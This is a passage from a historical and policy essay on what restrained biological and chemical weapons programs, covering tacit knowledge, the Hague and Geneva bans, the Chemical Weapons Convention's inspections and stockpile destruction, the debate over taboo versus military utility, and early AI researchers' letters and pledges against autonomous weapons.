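Staffing did hold several programs back, mainly because people who were willing to do the work did not know how. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that practical knowledge is the main barrier to making biological weapons. Living organisms are fragile and unpredictable, and much of the skill of handling them is hard to write down, so new staff usually have to learn it by practice, often beside someone who already has it. A program also needs specialists in several fields, and managers who can get them to solve problems together.

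The Soviet Union asked one of its laboratories to take over a production process that scientists at another site had designed. The laboratory employed experienced virologists, and its director was an expert on the virus in question, but they could not run the process until the original designers came to train them, and even then they needed five years. Former American weapons scientists estimated that it took them about 20 years to learn to work with the organisms they studied, although many had come from leading universities. Iraq bought equipment for large-scale production but could not use it properly until the right specialist joined the program in the late 1980s.

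*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough without the accumulated experience of people who have done the work.

Scholars disagree somewhat about how much this barrier limited the largest programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers even the American and Soviet results poor for the resources spent, and says the Soviet effort to engineer new weapons failed in its last 20 years. Smithson, who relies heavily on Alibek and other former staff, credits Soviet scientists with real breakthroughs. Former insiders may exaggerate their success, and American officials thought Alibek overstated how much the program could produce. But both scholars describe years of painstaking work by large teams, so they agree that the skills were slow to acquire.

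Secrecy made the problem worse. Managers kept teams apart so that nobody could see the whole program, but this also kept teams from learning what others had found, and mistakes took longer to discover. Iraq had attracted top graduates in the 1970s with offers of advanced study and foreign travel, but by the mid-1980s it further handicapped its program by valuing loyalty to the ruling party above grades or technical skill. Gould writes that distrust and secrecy inside Project Coast made normal scientific discussion impossible, and she judges the program to have been almost unproductive as science. Governments that hid or guarded the work to prevent objections and leaks therefore lowered its quality.

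A lack of skill limits a weapons program in a different way from moral objections. The Soviet virologists and the Iraqi engineers were trying to make the weapons work, and they would have had the same difficulties if every biologist in the world had approved. Norms may have contributed indirectly, since fear of exposure was one reason for the secrecy that slowed the programs. But a lack of skill only delays a determined state, and the delay shrinks as the staff gain experience.

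In principle, refusal could work when only a few people know how to do an essential job, because each of them is hard to replace. Iraq would probably have waited longer if the specialist it lacked had turned the job down. But people acquire most of the rarest skills inside a weapons program. When first recruited, a biologist is one of many candidates and may not know what the job involves. Ten years later, the same person may be nearly irreplaceable, but will already have spent those years making weapons.

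## Why did the chemical weapons treaty end programs when earlier bans had not?

The CWC was at least the third international agreement against poison gas. The first two banned ways of using gas in war but left states free to develop, make and store it. Neither could have ended a weapons program even if every member had obeyed, and neither prevented gas warfare.

### Two bans on use

In the Hague declaration of 1899, most European powers promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such projectiles yet. The American delegate Alfred Mahan, a naval officer, refused to sign because he saw no sense in outlawing a weapon that nobody had built and that might be no crueler than existing ones. The promise applied only in wars between parties to the declaration and lapsed as soon as a non-party joined the fighting.

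Germany was a party to the declaration when its forces first used lethal chlorine, at Ypres on April 22, 1915 (Pringle, The Nation, 2021). The gas came from containers in the German trenches, not shells, so officials could argue that the declaration did not apply. They also complained, with some justification, that French troops had already used tear gas. Britain answered with chlorine five months later. Well before the war ended, every major army was firing gas shells, which the declaration clearly prohibited. Historians usually estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people and injured more than a million.

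The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered more than projectiles, but states ignored it too. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined by the time Italian aircraft began using gas in Ethiopia at the end of 1935. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but these did not cut off its oil, and the League lifted them in the summer of 1936. Poor Toulabi notes that Italy also used gas in its colonial war in Libya, and that Japan used it in China during the 1930s and 1940s. Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so the ban did not bind it. None of these opponents could retaliate with gas, whereas the European armies in the Second World War could, and they did not use their stocks against each other.

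Iraq's use of gas against Iran, which began in 1983, was the largest since the First World War and injured tens of thousands of Iranians. Both countries belonged to the Protocol. UN investigators confirmed the attacks in 1984 and several times afterward, but the Security Council did little more than condemn them, partly because neither Washington nor Moscow wanted Iran to win. In March 1988 Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja in northern Iraq with conventional and chemical weapons. *Evidence Poisoning*, published on The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, puts the dead at three to five thousand, almost all civilians and about three-quarters women and children. The Protocol bans use "in war", so it arguably did not cover a government's attacks on its own citizens.

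The main lesson a government could draw from Iraq's gas attacks was that gas worked against an enemy who had little of it, and that the rest of the world would tolerate its use. But the attacks also frightened other governments. From the mid-1980s, some exporting countries worked together, in what became the Australia Group, to coordinate their controls on the materials Iraq had been buying. In January 1989, governments met in Paris to reaffirm the Protocol and called for an early treaty banning the weapons themselves.

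### What had changed by 1993

Diplomats had been trying to write a chemical weapons treaty for about twenty years. The split between the biological and chemical negotiations, which Kelle traces to the late 1960s, allowed the BWC to go ahead quickly while the chemical talks stalled over inspections. In 1984 George H. W. Bush, then vice president, took an American proposal for mandatory challenge inspections to the negotiations in Geneva. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, but accepted the principle in 1987 under Gorbachev. Kelle argues that the chemical treaty included verification, unlike the BWC, because suspicion had grown that states were cheating on the BWC and because the political climate had improved by the late 1980s.

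The Soviet Union went further at the Paris conference. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze announced that the country had stopped producing chemical weapons and would destroy its stockpile once it had built a plant to do so. Both superpowers had kept chemical weapons mainly for a war in central Europe, which had become very unlikely by 1990.

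The American stockpile was also getting old. The United States had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, and many of those it still had were deteriorating or no longer fitted the Army's guns and aircraft. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of the old stock in a bargain that let the Army replace some of it with binary munitions, which are safer to store because they keep their ingredients apart until use. Production ran from December 1987 to 1990. Vice President Bush, who later became known as the treaty's champion, had twice broken a tied Senate vote in favor of the new weapons in 1983.

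Supporters of the binary program argued that it would give Moscow a reason to negotiate. The timing is consistent with that argument, but Gorbachev was cutting nuclear and conventional forces in the same years, so he might have negotiated anyway. On June 1, 1990, he and Bush signed an agreement to end production and start destroying their stocks. History.com's *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons* reports that each side was to cut its arsenal by 80% while inspectors from the other watched. The agreement never took effect because Russia lacked the plants and the money to carry it out, but the United States stopped making binary weapons.

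Bush's government moved more slowly than he did. In September 1989 he had told the UN that the United States would keep a small part of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. The draft treaty required complete destruction within ten years, and no other country supported the American exception. Well into his presidency, officials in Washington still had no workable position on challenge inspections, although Bush himself had proposed them five years earlier. Few members of the large American delegation knew enough about the subject to contribute much. Pentagon officials resisted most, because they wanted to keep a reserve for retaliation and worried that foreign inspectors would learn secrets at bases unrelated to chemical weapons.

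The Gulf War ended the argument over the reserve. On May 13, 1991, ten weeks after the fighting stopped, Bush said in *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) that the war had "once again raised the specter of chemical weapons" and announced steps to speed up the negotiations. He accepted a complete ban and gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1996), a Heritage Foundation brief against ratification. When the treaty was ready in January 1993, Bush wrote in *Statement on Completion of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) of his "deep and abiding personal interest" in the ban. That month, 130 countries signed the treaty in Paris.

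It is unclear how much Bush had to overrule his generals by then. Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1985 to 1989, supported the treaty in an April 1997 newspaper article, *A Pact Critical to the Nation's Security*. He wrote that officers first ask what an arms control agreement would make them give up, and that here the answer was "nothing". The armed forces had concluded after the Gulf War that they did not need chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks, and Crowe says this was why Bush decided the country could renounce them. Crowe was trying to persuade a reluctant Senate and had reason to play down the sacrifice, but his claim would have been hard to make if serving commanders had still wanted the weapons.

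Chemical companies could easily have blocked the treaty, since inspectors would be visiting their plants, but the American industry helped write the rules. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to learn how to inspect without disrupting production, and the Soviet Union and other countries later held their own, according to another FAS chronology. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and Crowe cites a Chemical Manufacturers Association estimate that staying out could cost American firms hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect. Industry support probably helped a good deal, given that four years later the Bush administration rejected the inspection protocol for the BWC partly to protect drug companies' secrets.

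### How the inspections work

Each new member must declare its chemical weapons, any plants that have made them since 1946, and civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists. The lists rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so they would not detect a secret site that a government left off its list. Inspectors stay at destruction plants while the plants are operating. They visit civilian plants with a few days' notice at most, to confirm that each plant is doing what its owners say.

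A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on the other's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. However, the accused state can negotiate over access for several days and may cover sensitive equipment. This compromise owed a lot to the Pentagon's worries about secrets.

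In the treaty's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared that inspectors would find nothing and clear a guilty state, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection might still deter some cheating, though it must deter less the longer it goes unused.

Members of the CWC can decide by vote, a less noticed difference from the BWC. When they disagree about a violation, the other members can outvote the accused state and its supporters, whereas a single government can hold up everything in the BWC's working group.

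### What the treaty destroyed

Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons or their remnants, and all of them have finished destroying what they first declared:

| Country | Member since | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 1997 | 2007 |
| South Korea | 1997 | 2008 |
| India | 1997 | 2009 |
| Syria | 2013 | 2016 |
| Russia | 1997 | 2017 |
| Libya | 2004 | 2018 |
| Iraq | 2009 | 2018 |
| United States | 1997 | 2023 |

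The OPCW verified the destruction of 72,304.34 metric tonnes in all. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so the two countries accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total. The United States finished last, in July 2023, according to the OPCW's annual report (2024).

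Both countries had missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012. *Train Wreck* (Koplow 2012) calls the American delay a violation of the treaty, and legally it was. Hardly anyone suspected the United States of wanting to keep the weapons. Destroying them safely was slow and very expensive, and people who lived near the depots objected to burning them.

India's disclosure was the most awkward, because in 1992 it and Pakistan had promised in a joint declaration never to develop or possess chemical weapons. Five years later, as a new member of the CWC, India declared a stockpile. Like South Korea, it would probably have kept its stockpile secret without the treaty.

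Four countries were still outside the treaty when the Americans finished: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel has signed but never ratified.

### Libya and Syria

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to trade away his chemical and nuclear programs. American forces had recently overthrown Saddam Hussein, but Libya had also been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s, and historians disagree about which mattered more. Libya joined the CWC early in 2004. The treaty gave Libya a recognized way to prove that it had kept its side of the deal, but was not the reason for the deal. Gaddafi still cheated by leaving some chemical munitions undeclared. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new government found them and reported them to the OPCW.

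Syria joined the treaty under more direct pressure. On August 21, 2013, a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that President Bashar al-Assad give up his chemical weapons instead. American officials had spent the previous year preparing for a chance to remove them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and an international operation took most of it out of the country by mid-2014, during a civil war.

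Assad had not declared everything. OPCW and UN investigators concluded that his forces used chemical weapons several more times, including nerve gas in 2017. In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office, the first such suspension of any member. The suspension did not visibly change Assad's behavior.

The hidden weapons began to turn up only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In October 2025 the Executive Council approved faster, on-site destruction of whatever inspectors found, according to an OPCW monthly report (2026). In May 2026 inspectors working with the new government discovered 42 undeclared aerial bombs. In August they confirmed that Syria had destroyed the bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical weapons in the country since 2014. In early November they identified what seems to be equipment for making or using chemical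 weapons. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, gave these details in a speech on November 24, as reported by the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). The members have asked the Council to consider restoring Syria's full rights.

Inspectors had pointed out gaps in Syria's declaration for ten years, but Syria did not show them where to look until it had a government that wanted the weapons gone.

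### Russia

Russia destroyed its declared stockpile under international supervision, and is now the member that others most often accuse of breaking the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the US State Department found that Russia "retains an undeclared chemical weapons program" and had used chemical weapons in two assassination attempts. The targets were Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Britain, in 2018, and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Navalny survived the attack but died in an Arctic prison colony in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found a rare toxin in samples from his body, and accused Russia of murdering him with it. In *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny*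 (2026), FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, complains that Russia has faced no meaningful penalties for its violations.

The accusations about Ukraine concern many more attacks, mostly with tear gas. The CWC lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare, which settles most of the old argument about the Geneva Protocol and Vietnam. By July 2025, according to FDD (2025), Ukraine was alleging 9,905 Russian chemical attacks since 2022. That month the United States (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Laboratories working for the OPCW have confirmed riot control agents in samples from the front, but such tests cannot show who put them there.

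The dispute was still going on in late November 2026. Ukraine presented a 79-page report in which it blamed Russian troops for a 2024 tear gas attack. The OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026), but Russia's envoy dismissed the report, saying it was based on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop using tear gas in the war (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026). Russia makes the same charge against Ukraine, and its envoy says Russia regularly sends evidence to the OPCW (RIA Novosti, *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред*, 2026).

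If the accusations are right, Russia gave up a 40,000-tonne arsenal built for a war with NATO and kept the chemicals it could still use. Tear gas can force soldiers out of trenches, and an obscure poison may kill a dissident without leaving an obvious culprit. The quantities involved are probably tiny by comparison, but this would still be a serious failure for a treaty meant to rule out any use.

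### What the scientists contributed

Scientists did more for the CWC than for any other treaty in this history, mostly through meetings. Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist at the University of Sussex who devoted his career to the subject, ran the Harvard Sussex Program with Matthew Meselson. The program published a bulletin on the negotiations and brought together diplomats, officials, academic scientists and people from the chemical industry. From the early 1970s, Finland paid its chemists to develop methods for detecting chemical weapons in samples, so that inspectors would have agreed procedures to follow.

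The Pugwash conferences did similar work and continued it after the treaty took effect. Their study group on implementing the two conventions held its tenth workshop in November 1998, for which Perry Robinson (1998) wrote a history of the movement's efforts, *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*. In 2002 the group was preparing for the treaty's first review conference, according to Pugwash's *Oegstgeest meeting of the CBW Study Group* (2002).

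The timing suggests that this work by scientists and verification experts made only a limited difference. Pugwash had been discussing chemical weapons for decades, and verification experts had been at work for more than a decade, before the negotiations advanced. They advanced because Gorbachev accepted inspections and Bush gave up his reserve of chemical weapons. No one seems to have traced either decision to a scientist's influence, which did contribute to Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons.

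Once the two leaders wanted a treaty, though, someone had to work out how to inspect thousands of chemical plants without exposing their trade secrets. Governments had their own chemists, but the American delegation was so short of expertise that outside specialists must have been useful. Without them, the treaty would probably have come later or had weaker inspections. Weaker inspections might have mattered a lot, given how the BWC turned out.

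### Why the possessors joined

A government might give up chemical weapons because the treaty bound its rivals too, or because it no longer cared much about having the weapons. American behavior fits the second explanation better. Congress had ordered the destruction of the old stockpile eight years before the treaty opened, and the Army began the work in 1990. In 1991 Bush dropped his demand that every capable country join first, although Iraq, Libya and North Korea had given no sign that they would. South Korea joined even though North Korea, the one enemy it had to worry about, stayed out and was thought to have a large arsenal. South Korea evidently trusted its conventional forces and its American ally to deter an attack.

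The United States kept its chemical weapons after 1969 because the Soviet Union had them, and American production later resumed. The promise that Soviet stocks would also be destroyed, under inspection, surely made it easier for the Pentagon to give up its own. Egypt says it will not join the chemical weapons treaty while Israel remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a ban that would bind Israel only on chemical weapons does not offer Egypt enough.

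The superpowers valued chemical weapons in large part for deterring or answering an enemy's chemical weapons. If both sides disarmed, most of the reason for having them disappeared, so a treaty with inspections could do more than either side's good intentions. Assad, by contrast, used gas against rebels and civilians who had none, so a rival's promise to disarm could not have made it less useful to him.

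## Is it the taboo or the weapons' poor military value that restrains states?

The Chemical Weapons Convention worked with states that had little use left for the weapons but failed with Assad, who still found them useful. This suggests that states give up weapons that have little military value. Many scholars disagree and think that revulsion against poison and disease has stopped governments from using weapons that would have helped them, and perhaps from building them at all.

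The two camps are partly explaining different things. Those who stress military value mostly try to explain why so few states build biological weapons, while the best-known work on the taboo is about why states that already had chemical weapons did not use them.

### The case on each side

Cross and Carus argue that the record of biological warfare shows the weapons have little military value. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War were the only large-scale use, and the few smaller attacks achieved little or nothing. In their view, the norm against biological weapons arose because the weapons are of little use. They add that Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States and others of running secret programs, and that no country is known to have started one in response.

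Their other main evidence, that programs have not multiplied as the norms came under challenge, is less convincing. Elsewhere in the same article, they say the norms remain intact. If so, this evidence does not show what states would do without the norms.

Cross and Carus call the international relations scholar Michelle Bentley the best advocate of the opposite view. In an essay for *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a 2024 collection edited by Nathan Paxton, Bentley argues that policymakers have largely ignored the taboo against biological weapons, and that arms control should "recognize, formalize, and codify" the revulsion people feel. But a government that builds the weapons in secret may not share that revulsion.

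The political scientist Richard Price makes a more historical argument about chemical weapons in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995), stressing how much the ban owed to chance. Price and Tannenwald give more detail in *Norms and Deterrence*, a 1996 book chapter. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 agreed to ban gas shells largely because they thought the promise didn't matter. After the First World War, American and British chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Their claims frightened the public, which demanded a ban.

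At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its use anyway. The other delegates went along because the ban seemed to repeat earlier promises and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

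This history partly supports Cross and Carus, since governments accepted each ban when they seemed to be giving up nothing. But Price argues that the promises later mattered more than the people who made them expected. He also rejects the idea that gas was useless. Armies never agreed on its value and often judged it favorably.

### Why European armies did not use gas in the Second World War

The Second World War is the hardest case to explain, because most people expected gas to be used and both sides had prepared for it. Price and Tannenwald report a near consensus among historians on three reasons for the restraint: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public detested gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Scholars disagree about how much each reason mattered and why the armed forces were unready.

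There is good evidence that threats of retaliation deterred gas attacks in the Second World War. In May 1942 Winston Churchill publicly promised to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, as The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War* recounts. Herman Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, later said they did not use gas against the Normandy landings because the Allies controlled the air by then and he feared "incalculable consequences for our homeland". But fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing the other's cities with explosives and firebombs. Price and Tannenwald ask why gas should have frightened governments more than equally destructive attacks.

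Poor military value explains some of the German decisions. According to *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000), Germany did not have its newest agents ready to deliver when the war began. It then won its early campaigns without gas and ran short of raw materials. Gas would also have slowed an army that relied on fast armored advances. But this explanation fits Britain less well. Tests in December 1939 persuaded British officials that they had "a potential weapon of great value", and in 1944 British planners thought gas might help break through if the Allied advance stalled in Italy or France.

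Six years earlier, Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) had proposed a third explanation, that armed forces share beliefs about the right way to fight and resist weapons that do not fit them. Between the wars, governments had singled out three kinds of attack as inhumane: gas, the bombing of civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships. All three seemed militarily important, and in 1939 governments wanted to avoid all three, but only the restraint on gas lasted.

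Legro thinks the difference lay in what each service liked. Many British Army officers had hated gas in the First World War because it complicated the battlefield, brought civilian chemists into military affairs, and gave special privileges to the companies that handled it. The interwar army put its director of artillery in charge of gas, but artillerymen seem to have cared more about their horses than about technical equipment. The Royal Air Force could have delivered gas, but it believed in explosives and firebombs and did not want to give up space for them in its bombers. German officers also complained about chemists and thought gas made soldiers less aggressive.

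The strongest evidence for this theory is how commanders reacted when something went wrong:

| Date | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jaslo, killing several Germans | German commanders assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it, and stopped the Foreign Ministry from using it as propaganda |
| Late 1940 | Britain received reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia | The War Office rejected a threat of retaliation and decided not to publicize any attack |
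| Summer 1941 | German units reported five Soviet chemical attacks, and 12 soldiers had mustard gas wounds | German leaders conceded that one gas bomb might have fallen, and otherwise ignored the reports |
| 1942 | Reports left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China | The British Army preferred to ignore them, partly to protect India from gas attacks |
| December 1943 | German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari | The Allies covered up the release, and then planned to call it an accident and repeat that they would not use gas first |

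By contrast, when German aircraft bombed London by accident in 1940, Britain treated the raid as deliberate and retaliated. The RAF wanted a bombing campaign, but no British service wanted a gas war. A government that feared retaliation would also play down gas incidents, so the table does not rule out deterrence. However, Legro points out that the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence about Japan in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

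The taboo could still explain why the services neglected gas in the first place. Price argues that Germany gave gas a low priority at least partly because of the legal ban. An army with a tight budget has a good reason to cut a weapon that its government has promised not to use first. But officers' dislike of gas dated from the First World War, before the Geneva Protocol. It probably came from their experience of the weapon, and the law made it easier to act on.

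Moral revulsion did not restrain everyone. Churchill told his chief military assistant that morality had no place in decisions about gas. Germany withheld gas from the battlefield but murdered people with it in the Holocaust, so its leaders can hardly have found using it unthinkable.

The best evidence for the taboo comes from the Pacific. American troops faced Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been extremely effective, and Price and Tannenwald think Japan could not have retaliated with gas. The Americans used flamethrowers instead. Burning people alive is not obviously more humane than gassing them, so the distinction looks like a taboo rather than a calculation. President Roosevelt firmly opposed using gas, but he died in April 1945, and by then racist propaganda had made gas more acceptable to much of the American public. The war ended before an invasion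 of Japan could test how strong the restraint was.

### A statistical test

Among states that had chemical weapons, norms explained non-use better than deterrence did, according to a 2019 study in the Nonproliferation Review of twentieth-century wars between states. For each year of a war, the researchers examined whether each state used chemical weapons against each of its opponents. They could not observe deterrence or norms directly, so they gathered indicators such as military and industrial strength, alliances, nuclear capability and form of government, along with two measures of the norm's strength that they called experimental. They then used factor analysis to combine related indicators into a smaller number of scores, and tested which scores predicted the use of chemical weapons.

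The study has serious weaknesses, as Allison and Herzog (2019), in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, pointed out in the same journal. It reported 222 cases of chemical weapons use. The figure was actually the number of warring pairs in the underlying dataset, and in 173 of them neither chemical nor biological weapons appeared at all. Only 29 met the study's own threshold for a violation, and six of those involved other weapons, such as expanding bullets. The remaining 23 came from just four wars:

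- the First World War, with 18 of the 23
- Italy's invasion of Ethiopia
- Japan's war in China
- the Iran–Iraq War

Countries in an alliance do not decide independently whether to use gas, so the study had closer to four independent cases than 222. Most of those cases also come from the start of the century. Anything that increased after 1918 would therefore seem to predict restraint, whether it was the strength of the norm or the number of armored vehicles.

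The study also left out military utility. It implicitly assumed that every state with gas would use it unless a threat or a norm prevented it. Allison and Herzog think gas became less useful. It works best against people crowded together, unprotected and unable to move, and after 1918 armies put their soldiers in vehicles and spread them out. Gas returned in the Iran–Iraq War, which had trenches, a static front and massed infantry attacks. But the Korean War also had a static front for its last two years, and the United States did not use lethal gas there. Utility alone does not explain that very well, but American commanders may also have worried about the Soviet Union's stocks.

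The data did not cover civil wars or the 1991 Gulf War. Allison and Herzog found that most uses in the past eighty years were attacks on civilians, so the study measured the norm mainly where it is strongest.

### Two tests that neither theory passes

If biological and chemical weapons were merely useless, governments would have little reason to lie about them. States often develop ordinary weapons in secret too, but they usually reveal them once they work, because a secret weapon can't deter an enemy. They almost never reveal biological weapons. Iraq did not admit to using gas against Iran until the last year of the war, and even then it said it supported the general ban. Price and Tannenwald note that neither Iraq nor Italy in Ethiopia tried to defend gas as humane, as Germany had done in 1915. That argument would have persuaded nobody by the 1980s.

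The secrecy is evidence of a norm, but not of a taboo in the strict sense. A government that hides a weapons program has considered breaking the norm and decided that the weapon is worth the risk of being caught. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* cites research suggesting that elites and the public may be willing to break a taboo for military advantage. According to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, a survey designed to get around embarrassment found that a significant proportion of Americans support using chemical weapons but conceal it. If so, the norm depends partly on how people expect others to judge them, and it could weaken quickly if they discovered how many others agreed with them.

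The choice of victims is hard to reconcile with a universal taboo. Spain used mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s, and War on the Rocks notes that other European powers knew and said nothing. Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria also used gas on people who had little or none with which to retaliate, as deterrence and military utility would predict.

Price and Tannenwald reply that the taboo was never universal. The Hague declaration bound its members only toward one another, and joining such agreements was part of what made a country "civilized" in European eyes. Italy justified its attacks on Ethiopia by claiming that the country did not deserve to be considered civilized. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the use of gas by telling a European audience that they lived "on a civilized continent". In their view, the taboo protected people whom the attackers regarded as equals.

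The people whom European governments considered uncivilized were usually also unable to retaliate, so most of these cases fit both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, we need wars in which a state despised a weak enemy and still held back. Price and Tannenwald suggest several, including France's war in Indochina and America's in Vietnam. These wars suggest that something besides fear of retaliation restrained the stronger side, but in Vietnam the restraint covered only lethal gas. The United States also used herbicides there. *The Germy Paradox*, a series of posts by the blogger eukaryote, summarizes the political scientist Susan Martin's explanation that officials could present herbicides as acceptable because the alternative was nuclear weapons, which were also taboo.

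### How the norm lowers a weapon's value

The weapons' military value and the norm are hard to separate partly because each affects the other. Cross and Carus argue that biological weapons make a poor strategic deterrent because a government would have to announce that it had them and meant to use them, which the treaty and the norm make untenable. So part of the weapons' low military value comes from the ban, since without it a country could display them openly, as others do with missiles.

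Governments had promised not to use gas first, so armies spent little on it, trained with it less and had fewer plans for it when war came. This unfamiliarity made gas less useful, which gave commanders another reason not to use it. Afterward, the fact that nobody had used it became an argument against it. Price recounts that a speaker at a 1990 Senate hearing said gas must be reprehensible since even Hitler had not used it. Nobody in the room knew why Germany had held back. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* quotes a later book in which Price says the taboo increasingly served "as its own rationale".

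*Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, a 2019 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise treats taboos, norms, deterrence and lack of benefit as restraints that often reinforce one another. They can also weaken together. When Assad used gas and stayed in power, other governments could see that it might help a regime survive and that the penalties were bearable. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) blames inconsistent enforcement in Syria, as well as Russian and North Korean assassinations. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks predicted that weak international reactions would make poisons just another tool for assassins. A hard-to-trace poison is more useful to an assassin than a germ bomb is to a general, so the norm is weakest against assassination, where the weapons are most useful.

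The evidence suggests that military utility is the stronger influence overall, and that the norm matters most when a weapon's value is modest or disputed. Nixon's decision on toxins fits that description, as does British gas policy in 1944, when planners saw possible uses for gas but the air force preferred conventional bombs. No case in this history shows a norm alone stopping a government convinced it needed the weapon to survive.

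### Not using a weapon and not having one

The Second World War is a poor guide to whether norms can end weapons programs, because the armies that did not use gas kept making and storing it. The threat of retaliation discourages a state from using a weapon but also gives it a reason to build one, since it needs a stock to threaten retaliation in kind. Successful deterrence would therefore leave large, unused arsenals like those in Europe in 1945.

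The Soviet armed forces may never have planned how to use their biological weapons, and according to eukaryote, most large biological programs after 1945 also produced few concrete war plans. A norm against using the weapons puts little pressure on programs that do so little planning for their use.

Soldiers, doctors and journalists may notice a gas attack, and the victims' government has a strong reason to publicize it, but a weapons laboratory can work in secret for years. A norm that works by threatening a government's reputation should therefore restrain use more than development, unless inspectors or defectors expose the program.

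A state can also accept the norm against using chemical weapons and reject the norm against having them. Price and Tannenwald observe that the Arab governments that opposed the chemical weapons treaty in the 1990s objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones, but did not defend gas warfare. Agreement that nobody should use gas was already widespread by then, but the treaty against possessing it came 68 years after the Geneva Protocol.

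## What have AI researchers done to keep their work out of weapons, and what came of it?

AI researchers had no treaty like the Geneva Protocol to build on when they began to organize in 2015. None singled out autonomous weapons, few people outside the field had thought about them, and armed forces wanted AI. Since then researchers have tried open letters, a pledge, a boycott and staff protests, and one AI company has refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

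### Letters and a pledge

The 2015 open letter called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk received most of the press coverage, but the signers also included the heads of leading AI laboratories, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook. The signers promised nothing about their own work and remained free to take any job.

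Governments had begun discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014, before the letter was published. In December 2016 they agreed to set up a formal group of experts, and the letter's publicity probably helped. The group's first meeting, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because some governments had not paid their dues. On the day it was due to open, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries published a second letter, organized by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and asked the diplomats to find a way to protect everyone from it, but did not explicitly demand a ban. The group first met that November, but governments have still not agreed on a treaty.

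In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge in which about 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and other organizations, including Google DeepMind, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Like the biologists' and chemists' pledge of 1987, it had no monitoring and no penalty for breaking it. Governments had not agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, and a signer could still write targeting software for a human operator without breaking the promise.

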